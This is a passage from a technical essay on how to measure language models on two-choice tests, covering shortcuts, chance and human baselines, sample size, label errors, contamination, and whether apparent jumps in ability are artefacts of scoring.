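A model can also score 50% by doing very well on one group of items and very badly on another. The clearest case is HANS, a test introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) to expose a shortcut. Each item asks whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but it contains all the same words. A model that answers "implied" whenever the words overlap will get this item wrong. McCoy and colleagues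 wrote templates so that this kind of shortcut gives the right answer on half of the 30,000 items and the wrong answer on the rest.

They tested four models trained on an ordinary collection of such sentence pairs, in which 2,158 examples supported the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. One of them, ESIM, scored 98–100% on the items where the shortcut works and 1–2% on the others, averaging 50%. BERT, then one of the best models, scored 95–99% and 4–16%, averaging 55%, so both models averaged close to chance without guessing.

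The margin model can describe this if the shortcut adds a fixed amount c to the margin on half the items and subtracts it on the other half:

accuracy = ½ × Φ((μ + c) / s) + ½ × Φ((μ − c) / s)

With c = 3 and s = 1, μ values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give accuracies of 50, 51, 58, 75, 92 and 99%. Accuracy barely changes at first, then rises steeply, even though μ, which is still the average margin, grows steadily. A constant preference for "yes" over "no" has the same effect on a balanced test.

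Larger models rely less on the overlap shortcut, but the improvement may begin only above a certain size. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found no gain on HANS between the two small models BERT-tiny and BERT-medium, while "large" versions of three model types consistently beat the "base" versions. Size was not the only factor, since ALBERT models overcame the shortcut with fewer parameters than BERT-small, and longer fine-tuning also helped. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) also found that larger BERT models generally depended less on the shortcut.

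Negation can push scores below chance. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, turned ordinary questions into negated ones with two options, such as "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage". A model that overlooks the "not" picks "love", and the better it is at ordinary questions, the more often it will be wrong. They measured three things in a series of GPT-3 models with further training:

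| Model | Ordinary questions | Telling negated from ordinary questions | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 71% |

Accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. It fell as the models got better at answering questions, and recovered once they could distinguish negated questions from ordinary ones. The last two models are later versions of davinci, so the recovery reflects changes in training rather than a simple increase in size.

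Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy on negated questions as t × n + (1 − t)(1 − n), where t is the accuracy on ordinary questions and n is the probability that the model takes the negation into account. The formula predicts about 14%, 85% and 93% for the three davinci models, which matches the direction of the trend but not the actual scores. They meant it to explain the shape of the curve, not to predict scores, and they used 100 questions from a subset chosen to make the trends easy to see.

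The same formula shows how such a test could produce a jump from chance. If half the items are ordinary and half are negated, overall accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + n × (t − ½)

While n is zero, accuracy stays at exactly 50%, even if t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If n then rises from 0 to 1, accuracy jumps to 90%. The jump would include all the earlier progress in question answering that did not show in the score.

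*Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives a general version of this explanation. A task may contain an easier "distractor task" with a different answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task and so are consistently wrong, and large models may do the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) lists possible distractors for several tasks, such as repeating a famous quotation when the instruction asks for a new ending, but calls the list speculative.

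### Easy and hard questions that move in opposite directions

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) propose that opposing trends explain many of the recorded jumps. They tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks known for jumps, including MMLU and the Persian questions from BIG-Bench. Most of these tasks have about four options, so the results apply to two-choice tests only by analogy.

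For each task, they located the start of the jump by eye, at about 3 × 10²² FLOP on MMLU. They rated each question's difficulty by how much probability the models below that point assigned to the correct option, then sorted the questions by difficulty into ten groups (three for some analyses). They measured performance with a variant of the Brier score, −(1 − q)², where q is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options.

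As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Before the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The average rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began rising again. One of the hard questions asks where "heat doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct answer.

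The weak point of this design is that Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the smaller models' scores and then plotted those same scores. Small models may share habits, such as preferring one answer letter, that help on some questions and hurt on others. Sorting would put these two kinds of question in separate groups, and the groups' scores would drift apart as the models became more decisive, even if no model understood the questions. Larger models without those habits would do better on the group the habits had hurt, which would look like a U-shape. This selection effect explains the easy group less well, because that group's second rise begins at about the point where the habits should stop helping.

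Wu and Lo's checks give mixed support. They found no opposed trends when they applied the same procedure to three tasks with steady improvement, which suggests that sorting questions by difficulty does not create these trends on its own. But the U-shape on hard questions depends on the measure. With plain accuracy, the hardest groups stayed near zero with no clear U-shape, though the easiest group still rose and fell. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share among the options, the declines disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked.

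Average accuracy can also follow a U-shape because the mix of successful and failed training runs changes as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found this in small models trained to count, many times over with different random seeds. As the models became wider, average accuracy across all runs fell and then rose, but average accuracy among the runs that reached at least 50% rose steadily.

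The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats Wu and Lo's explanation, but a direct retest still seems to be missing. Such a test would sort the questions by difficulty using one set of models and track accuracy in another set, or it would use a human measure of difficulty. *CurveShift* (2026) used a human measure for AI agents, the time that people need for each task. The fastest gains seemed to move towards harder tasks over time, but a statistical model with a single ability score for each agent reproduced most of this pattern without assuming a new kind of improvement. In such a model, success never falls as ability grows, so a U-shape that remained after independent sorting would be good evidence for opposed trends.

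### A missing skill

The average margin can also stay at zero because nothing a model knows helps with the task until it learns one particular skill. The parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, shows how this is possible. Someone who knows two of three random bits still has a 50% chance of getting the parity right, the same as someone who knows none.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a test case of 500 parity subtasks, each with two possible answers. In each subtask, a small neural network had to find the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and some subtasks were much more common in training than others. Performance on a single subtask stayed flat, then improved suddenly once there was enough data or enough neurons. The subtasks improved at different points, roughly from the most to the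 least common, so the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

Their theory treats skills as units that a network has either learned or not. The frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). With α = 0.4, as in the experiment, the 100th skill is about 25 times rarer than the 10th. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, it needs about 25 times as much data to learn the 100th skill as to learn the 10th.

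Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but more often it improved at several. They suggest that predictions that improve at one size depend on one skill, while those that improve at several depend on many. If so, accuracy should rise sharply on a test whose items all need the same skill, and gradually on a test whose items draw on many skills. However, their abrupt examples are hand-picked extremes, and some of the sudden drops may be noise. Ruling this out would require repeated training runs with different seeds.

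### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results for models that are still at chance:

| Check | Hidden steps | Opposed groups | Missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test single steps or shorter items | Accuracy above 50% | Little change | Accuracy still about 50% |
| Split the items by whether a suspected shortcut gives the right answer | No large difference | One half far above 50%, the other far below | Both halves about 50% |
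| Follow the items across model sizes | Short items improve first | The half on which the shortcut fails catches up | Items that need the skill improve together |

The hidden-steps formula implies that 2 × accuracy − 1 equals p^k, so it can be tested further with items of different lengths. A model with a reliability of 0.9 per step should score about 90% with two steps, 80% with five and 67% with ten. If accuracy doesn't fall like this, the steps are not independent or something else is causing the errors. Splitting the items only by their correct answer would not distinguish a model that answers "no" when it loses track from one with a constant preference for "no".

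A missing skill is the hardest explanation to establish, because the evidence for it is that no other explanation has been found. On a short test, a very small positive margin looks the same as a missing skill. Even with 10,000 items, a score of 51% is only two standard errors above chance. Progress may also be visible inside a network before it affects the answers. Barak describes networks learning parity whose error dropped abruptly, although the weights on the relevant bits had been changing more gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends experiments on the network itself, such as disabling the suspected mechanism to see whether the ability disappears, and restoring it to see whether the ability returns.

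More than one explanation can apply to the same test. In the experiments on negation, a shortcut pushed accuracy below chance, and accuracy recovered only after the models learned a separate skill. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the point at which accuracy recovered by fine-tuning GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences about film reviews and varying the share that contained a negation. With 0.01% negated sentences, larger models did worse on negated items. With 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased, and with 1%, larger models did better.

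## What are chance level and human level on a two-choice test?

A claim that accuracy jumped from chance to near-human level relies on two reference scores, and both can vary for the same test. The chance level depends on how a model answers when it cannot do the task, and the human level depends on who took the test and under what conditions.

### When chance is not 50%

A model that picks between two options with equal probability answers half the questions correctly on average, even if the correct answer is nearly always yes, because each pick has a 50% chance of matching the correct answer. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove this in an appendix to *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*.

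But a model that cannot do a task need not pick evenly. Suppose a share π of the items are true and the model says yes to a share r of all items without regard to their content. Then

accuracy = π × r + (1 − π) × (1 − r)

If 70% of items are true, a model that can't tell true items from false ones scores 50% if it answers yes half the time, 58% if it answers yes 70% of the time, and 70% if it always answers yes. A model family could therefore rise from 50% to 70% just because its larger members always answer yes. The chance level for such a test is 70%, since anyone can reach that score without reading the questions. BoolQ has the same problem.

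A preference for the first option has the same effect if the correct option comes first more often than second. The usual remedy is to ask every question in both orders. A model that always picks the first option then gets one version of each question right and scores 50%. A stricter rule gives credit only if the model answers both versions correctly, so always picking the first option scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%.

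### Balanced accuracy, the correction for guessing and d′

On a test where 70% of the items are true, a model that says yes to 95% of the true items and 85% of the false ones has an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 71%. That is only one point above the 70% it would get by always saying yes, though it is far above 50%.

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the unequal classes by averaging the accuracy on true items and the accuracy on false items:

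balanced accuracy = (0.95 + 0.15) / 2 = 55%

Always saying yes gives 50% on this measure, and so does any other way of answering that ignores the content.

The correction for guessing rescales a score so that the chance level g becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

For the example model, the correction gives 42% with g = 0.5, but only 3% with the more appropriate g = 0.7. Applied to balanced accuracy, where g is always 0.5, it gives 10%, which is the difference between the model's two rates of answering yes, 95% and 85%. The correction assumes that every answer is either reliably correct or a guess. Under that assumption, the example model answers 10% of the items reliably and guesses yes on 94% of the rest.

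Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate an observer's sensitivity from a preference for one answer, makes a different assumption. Every item produces some amount of evidence for "yes". The amounts follow a bell curve for false items and the same curve shifted upwards for true items, and the model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

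d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true items answered "yes", the false-alarm rate is the share of false items answered "yes", and z is the inverse of the function Φ from the margin model. For the example, d′ = 1.64 − 1.04 = 0.61. In the margin model with a constant preference for "yes", d′ equals 2μ/s, so it does not depend on the preference.

| How the model answers | Yes to true items | Yes to false items | Accuracy, 70% true | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
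|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Example model | 95% | 85% | 71% | 55% | 0.61 |
| Same d′, no preference for yes | 62% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 0.61 |

The last two rows describe models that separate true from false items equally well. The one that leans towards yes scores higher on plain accuracy but lower on balanced accuracy. For a d′ of 0.61, 71% is about the highest accuracy that any cutoff can give on this test, so even a model with the best cutoff would barely beat giving the same answer every time.

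The two theories predict different accuracies if the example model were to lose its preference for yes. Its accuracy on a balanced test would stay at 55% if it either knows the answer or guesses, but would rise to 62% if it has graded evidence. A researcher can check which theory fits by changing the wording so that the model says yes less often.

d′ becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and it is undefined for a model that always says yes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by adding 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate.

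### Tests with the essential input removed

Balanced classes do not guarantee a chance level of 50%, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. A direct check is to retest the model without the part of the item it is supposed to need, such as the passage in a question about a passage, or the definition of the invented word in a WinoDict item.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about images. They gave four leading models the questions from six tests without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes/no questions about radiology images, and the questions in most of the others have four or five options. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

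MedXpertQA-MM tests medical expertise with 2,000 five-option questions, so guessing would score 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65.9% correctly with the images and 49.2% without them. Comparing 65.9% with 20% would credit the model with much more use of the images than comparing it with 49.2%.

On two-choice tests, the share of accuracy that a model keeps when the images are removed is misleading. A model that scores 80% with the images and 50% without them, by guessing, keeps 62.5% of its accuracy even though it gets nothing from the text. Correcting for guessing fixes this, since 80% becomes 60% and 50% becomes 0%, so the share kept is zero.

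A model can beat experts by using only cues in the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same test, it outperformed every leading model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its training questions came from the same source as the test, so it could learn patterns in how people and programs had written the questions.

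The prompt also affects these baselines. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell in most question categories. Telling a model that the input is missing can therefore underestimate how much it gets from the question's wording. The baseline also has to come from the same model as the score it is compared with. If larger models are better at using cues in the wording, the chance level rises with size, and comparing their scores with a flat 50% line would suggest an ability they don't have.

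Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a test by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models gets right without the image. With three models, this deleted about three quarters of the questions on each of three tests. The rule hardly works on a two-choice test, because at least one of three random guesses would be correct on 87.5% of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to 536 yes/no questions with five models. It flagged 86% of the questions, while five random guesses per question would have flagged 97%. The models' share was lower partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing.

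Deleting questions can also push the remaining scores too low. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, which is below chance. The rule deletes questions whose wording points to the right answer but keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one. On a two-choice test, it is safer to keep all the questions and report accuracy with and without the input.

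### How many items it takes to tell a score from chance

Even with the right baseline, a score varies by luck. If the items are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p on n items is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 items, 2.5 with 400 and 1.6 with 1,000. Random guessing scores within two standard errors of 50% about 95% of the time, which on 100 items means between 40% and 60%. On a one-sided test at the 5% level, a model needs at least 59 correct answers out of 100 to count as better than chance.

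A score below that threshold does not show that the model is guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 55% will miss it more often than not. To have a good chance of detecting a small lead, a test needs this many items:

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Here p is the model's true accuracy, 1.645 sets the 5% one-sided level, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

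| True accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 40 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 52% | about 3,900 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

Halving the lead over chance roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. A short test therefore measures the flat part of a curve worst. Three models with true accuracies of 50, 52 and 54% show a steady improvement, but a 200-item test would usually place all three "at chance". *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, cites work by Card and colleagues, who found that many standard language tests are too small to detect the effects that papers claim.

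An error bar shows the same information more directly. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 items, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

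On a two-choice test, which interval is used matters more at the upper end of a jump than at the lower end. For 55 correct answers out of 100, the common interval runs from 45 to 65% and the Wilson interval from 45 to 64%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the common interval is a single point at 100%, which would mean complete certainty after 20 questions, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100%.

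Models that write out their answers may answer the same question differently on each attempt, which adds another kind of noise to the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging several answers per question. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question instead of using one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. Averaging more answers cannot remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

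Miller also advises comparing two models question by question instead of subtracting their overall scores. If both tend to miss the same questions, much of the noise cancels out. This helps little at the bottom of a jump, where models are guessing, because a guessing model's errors are unrelated to another model's. On 100 items, the difference between two guessing models has a standard error of 7 percentage points under either method.

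### The best of many prompts

These calculations assume a single attempt, but researchers often try several prompts and report the best result. If a model guesses on all 100 items with each of ten prompts, its scores will average 50%, but the best of the ten will average about 58%.

Yauney and Mimno therefore propose a stronger baseline: the expected score of the best of t random guessers, where t is the number of prompts tried. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right, then

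expected best score = (1/n) × Σ k × (F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t)

with the sum running over all values of k from 0 to n. The term in brackets is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly k items right. With 1,000 items, the best of ten guessers averages only about 52%, so the problem is worst on small tests.

The probability that the best of t guessers gets at least k items right is 1 − F(k − 1)^t, where F(k − 1) is the probability that a single guesser gets fewer than k right. A single guesser has a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more out of 100 right, so that score would count as significant at the 5% level. For the best of ten guessers, the chance is 25%, and the score needed to reach the 5% level rises from 59 to 64.

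Yauney and Mimno measured how often this changes a conclusion by testing six models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 BIG-Bench tasks of at most 200 items each. They stored the models' parameters at low precision to make the tasks harder, and for most tasks tried 200 different sets of examples in the prompt. The best prompt beat the ordinary random baseline in 255 of 288 cases but the stronger baseline in only 199. So 22% of the results that appeared above chance were no better than expected from the luckiest guesser.

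The effect was smaller in published results with stronger models or fewer prompts. On BIG-Bench Hard, with ten prompts per task, only 3.3% of the apparent successes failed the stronger baseline. Prompt search is thus most misleading for weak models on small tests, the conditions at the start of a supposed jump.

The stronger baseline can be too strict because it assumes that guesses under different prompts are independent. A model that gives nearly the same answers under all ten prompts has effectively made little more than one attempt. If researchers choose the prompt on one set of items and measure accuracy on another, 50% is a fair baseline for a balanced test. Otherwise, readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried, which papers rarely report. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that stated they had reported the best of several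 prompts, and only one gave the number of attempts. Searching many tasks for jumps can produce false ones through the same kind of selection.

### Items that share a source

The standard error formula also assumes that each item provides new information. Test makers often write many items from one template or ask several questions about one passage, and a model that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too.

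*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates, using school mathematics problems with 20 versions of each template that differed in names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, with 10 versions of each.

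Statisticians describe the loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between the results on two items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so 10 versions per template give a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13. On a two-choice test with the same correlation, the standard error at chance would be 14 points instead of 5.

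The correlation differs greatly between tests. Qiu found a typical value of only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. On three tests, Miller found that standard errors that allow for shared sources were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as ordinary ones. The largest ratio was for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

Such a correction needs enough sources. In Qiu's experiment, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with 10. For tests with few templates, Qiu instead estimated ρ from other templates or from earlier models' results. For ordinary accuracy, the intervals then contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

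HANS, one of the tests in which researchers have looked for jumps, has 30,000 items built from a limited set of templates. If a model gives the same answer to every version of a template, it gives far fewer than 30,000 independent answers, and its score can move by several points when its answer to a single template changes.

### Requiring above-chance scores before comparing models

A difference between two models means little if one of them may not have understood the task. Hou and colleagues therefore used a minimum requirement, which they call a gate, when they compared 54 open models with people on 13 tasks from psychology. Before interpreting a difference, they checked whether it also held among the models that passed the gate.

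For most of the two-choice tasks, a model passed the gate if its accuracy was significantly above chance on a one-sided test at the 5% level. For tasks in which the model had to detect a target, its hit rate had to be significantly higher than its false-alarm rate, which excludes a model that answers yes to everything.

In the 2-back task, one of the detection tasks, the model sees a series of letters and must say whether the current one is the same as the letter two positions earlier. Thirty-two of the 54 models scored significantly above chance at the 5% level, but 19 of those had a balanced accuracy below 60%, and only three reached 80%. A statistically significant lead over chance can thus be very small. Even if all 54 models were guessing, two or three would be expected to pass this test by luck.

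A model can also pass a gate without doing the intended task. In the Stroop task, the model must name the color in which a word appears. The gate used only trials in which the word and the color match, so a model could pass by reading the word. When they didn't match, the models' average accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%.

### Which people set the human level

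The human score is often the least well documented part of a comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduced or used tests of language models, found that 146 compared the results with human performance and 305 did not. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) points out that even papers with such a comparison may leave out how many people took part or how expert they were.

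Choosing different people can change the human level more than changing a model's size changes its score. "Human level" may refer to the average member of the public, the average expert or the best expert. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, used the best expert. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid them to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, had at least two attempt each task and took the best attempt as the baseline. Taking the best attempt raises the baseline, which is the best-of-many effect again, at the upper end. If results follow a bell curve, the expected score is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for the better of two people and 1.5 above it for the best of ten.

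Combining several people's answers raises the human level further. If each person is right 80% of the time and they make their errors independently, a majority vote of seven is right 97% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice because people tend to find the same items hard. Still, a model that scores 85% could be above or below "human level" on the same test, depending on whether the baseline is one person or a panel.

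A human baseline is more precise when more people take the test, just as a model's score is more precise when the test has more items. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over five people has a standard error of 4.5 points, and an average over 100 people has a standard error of 1 point. BrainBench's baseline comes from 171 experts, an unusually large number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires researchers to report the number of participants and their qualifications, and also calls for a description of how they recruited them.

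An average also hides differences within the group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a set of questions answered by 189 US and UK residents aged 19 to 78. The published data contain no information on individuals, so readers can't work out how well particular subgroups did, such as the most educated participants.

Participants' motivation matters because careless answers are hard to spot on a two-choice test. If a fifth of the participants click at random and the rest are right 90% of the time, the group averages 82%. A model that scores 85% would then count as "above human level" despite being less accurate than the people who tried. One way to guard against this is to include dummy questions that tell participants which answer to select, which exposes those who do not read. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions at work, did this and had seven people answer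 each of its 1,200 real questions, with the same instructions as the models.

People and models should also face the same items under the same conditions, but often they do not. Hou and colleagues took their human data from earlier studies in which people had to rely on memory, while the models had access to the whole text. The models repeated lists of nine digits with 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for people, and the researchers warn that these scores do not measure the models' memory capacity. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a similar warning by the psychologist Chaz Firestone that performance can differ because of how a test is administered, even when the underlying competence is the same.

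### The ceiling set by label errors

Neither people nor models can reach 100% on a test whose answer key contains mistakes. If a share e of the labels on a two-choice test are wrong at random, someone with a true accuracy a gets a score of

score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Random label errors don't change the 50% chance level, but they shrink a model's lead over it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the lead shrinks by a tenth, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86% and a perfect model scores 95%. A model that scores well above 95% has probably learned some of the labeling mistakes.

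Errors in an answer key are more common where the right answer is open to dispute. On those questions, careful people may disagree with the key while a model trained on similar labels agrees with it. This could partly explain the human average of 80% on Word-in-Context, since people sometimes disagree about whether two uses of a word have the same meaning. If so, a model that scored above 80% might have become better at predicting the test makers' decisions than at understanding words.

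It is uncertain how common the problem is. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 widely used language tests. These problems include leaked test items and unbalanced samples as well as wrong labels and ambiguous questions, so the figure is not a rate of label errors. To estimate e for a particular test, experts have to recheck a random sample of its items without seeing the answer key.

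### Equal averages with different errors

A model can match average human accuracy but make different errors. Suppose a person and a model both score 80% on a balanced yes/no test. The person might get 80% of the "yes" items and 80% of the "no" items right, while the model gets 100% and 60%. Even if they are equally accurate on each class, they may fail on different items. They would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the items if their errors were independent, and on 100% if they failed on the same items.

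An average over several models can mislead in the same way. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the model must respond to one color and hold back for another. On average, the models wrongly responded on 25% of the trials where they should have held back, close to the human rate of 21%. But the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more made no such errors, so the average was close to the human rate only because the smaller models, on average, made more errors than people.

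Models and people also differ in confidence, which accuracy does not measure. On two-choice questions of general knowledge, the models averaged 66% accuracy and people 72%. The models reported more confidence (86% against 79%), but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, people were more confident in the correct one 71% of the time and the models 57%, counting ties as half. This matters when judging whether a model with near-human accuracy could replace a person, because a person who reports being unsure gives others a chance to check.

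### Contamination and saturation

A model can also score near human level because it has seen the test before. Many tests have been on the internet for years, along with their answers, so they may be in the model's training text. This problem is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that the score of a model that has seen the test is not comparable with the score of a person seeing the questions for the first time.

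A model can reach human level on a two-choice test by memorizing only some of the answers and guessing the rest. If it has memorized a share k of the answers and has accuracy a on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) × a. With guessing, a is 0.5, so a model that has memorized 60% of the answers scores 80%, the human average on Word-in-Context. If larger models memorize more, contamination could make scores rise with model size even though none of the models can do the task.

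Current models show signs of this. Asadi and colleagues found that, when the images were removed from two medical and scientific tests, Gemini 3 Pro did better if the prompt named the test. They suggest that the model had learned the patterns of these tests, and perhaps some of the questions, during training. The name also indicates what kind of question to expect, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with newly written questions would be.

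Scores near the top raise a different problem, saturation: the best models score so close to each other and to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured this by dividing the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by its standard error, R, and calculating

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7).

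That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating the results. For a test with 400 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, the index is 0.86 ("high") with the square root but 0.05 ("low") with all 400 items. When they recalculated the index using the full number of items, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the tests remained similar.

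Older tests tended to be more saturated, and keeping test items secret made no clear difference. But the comparison included only four tests with secret items, so it cannot rule out that secrecy helps.

Reaching human level on a test does not mean that accuracy has saturated. On a test where people average 80%, models can pass the human average and still differ from each other by 10 points or more. Close to 100%, as in the margin model, accuracy barely rises as models improve. A family of models may therefore improve at a steady rate throughout the upper half of its size range, even if its accuracy curve rises steeply from chance and then levels off near 100%.

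## Does the jump vanish when the same answers are scored differently?

Some recorded jumps vanish when researchers give partial credit for the same answers. The clearest cases are in arithmetic, where small models score close to 0%. The evidence is weaker for two-choice questions, because the smooth scores that replace accuracy can improve while a model is only guessing.

### The argument that the metric causes the jump

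Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a model family can improve steadily and still appear to gain an ability suddenly, because of how researchers score its answers. Their argument starts from the loss on a single token of the answer:

1. The loss falls as a power law, loss = (N / c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative.
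2. The probability of getting the token right is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.
3. If the answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right (exact match), the model succeeds with probability p^L, provided the errors are independent.
4. If the researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is L × (1 − p), which changes in proportion to p.

The count in step 4 approximates the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The table applies these formulas to an invented model family whose loss falls to a quarter with every tenfold increase in size:

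| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five tokens right | Wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4 | 2% | 0% | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 0.06 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

This calculation is the same as the one for hidden steps, except that it leaves out guessing. Between the two smallest models, exact match stays below 1%, but the number of wrong tokens already falls from 4.9 to 3.2. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent, and claim only that the curves have the same general shape as the published ones.

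"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" names two causes of apparent jumps besides the choice of metric. A test with too few questions can't distinguish very low accuracy from zero, and a model family with few large models leaves the steep part of the curve unmeasured.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits, but the same answers improved gradually when scored by token edit distance.

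The researchers then generated more test problems. On the larger test, all four models scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Test size matters because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting nothing right on 200 problems.

A larger test helps much less on two-choice questions. If guessing never succeeds, about 1,600 items give an 80% chance of seeing at least one correct answer from a model with 0.1% accuracy. On two-choice questions, distinguishing 50.1% accuracy from the 50% expected from guessing takes about 1.5 million items for the same reliability.

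Even in arithmetic, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the jump vanished. The plot for the larger test has a logarithmic accuracy axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks like one more step. It also questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one digit replacement away although it is 7,000 too low.

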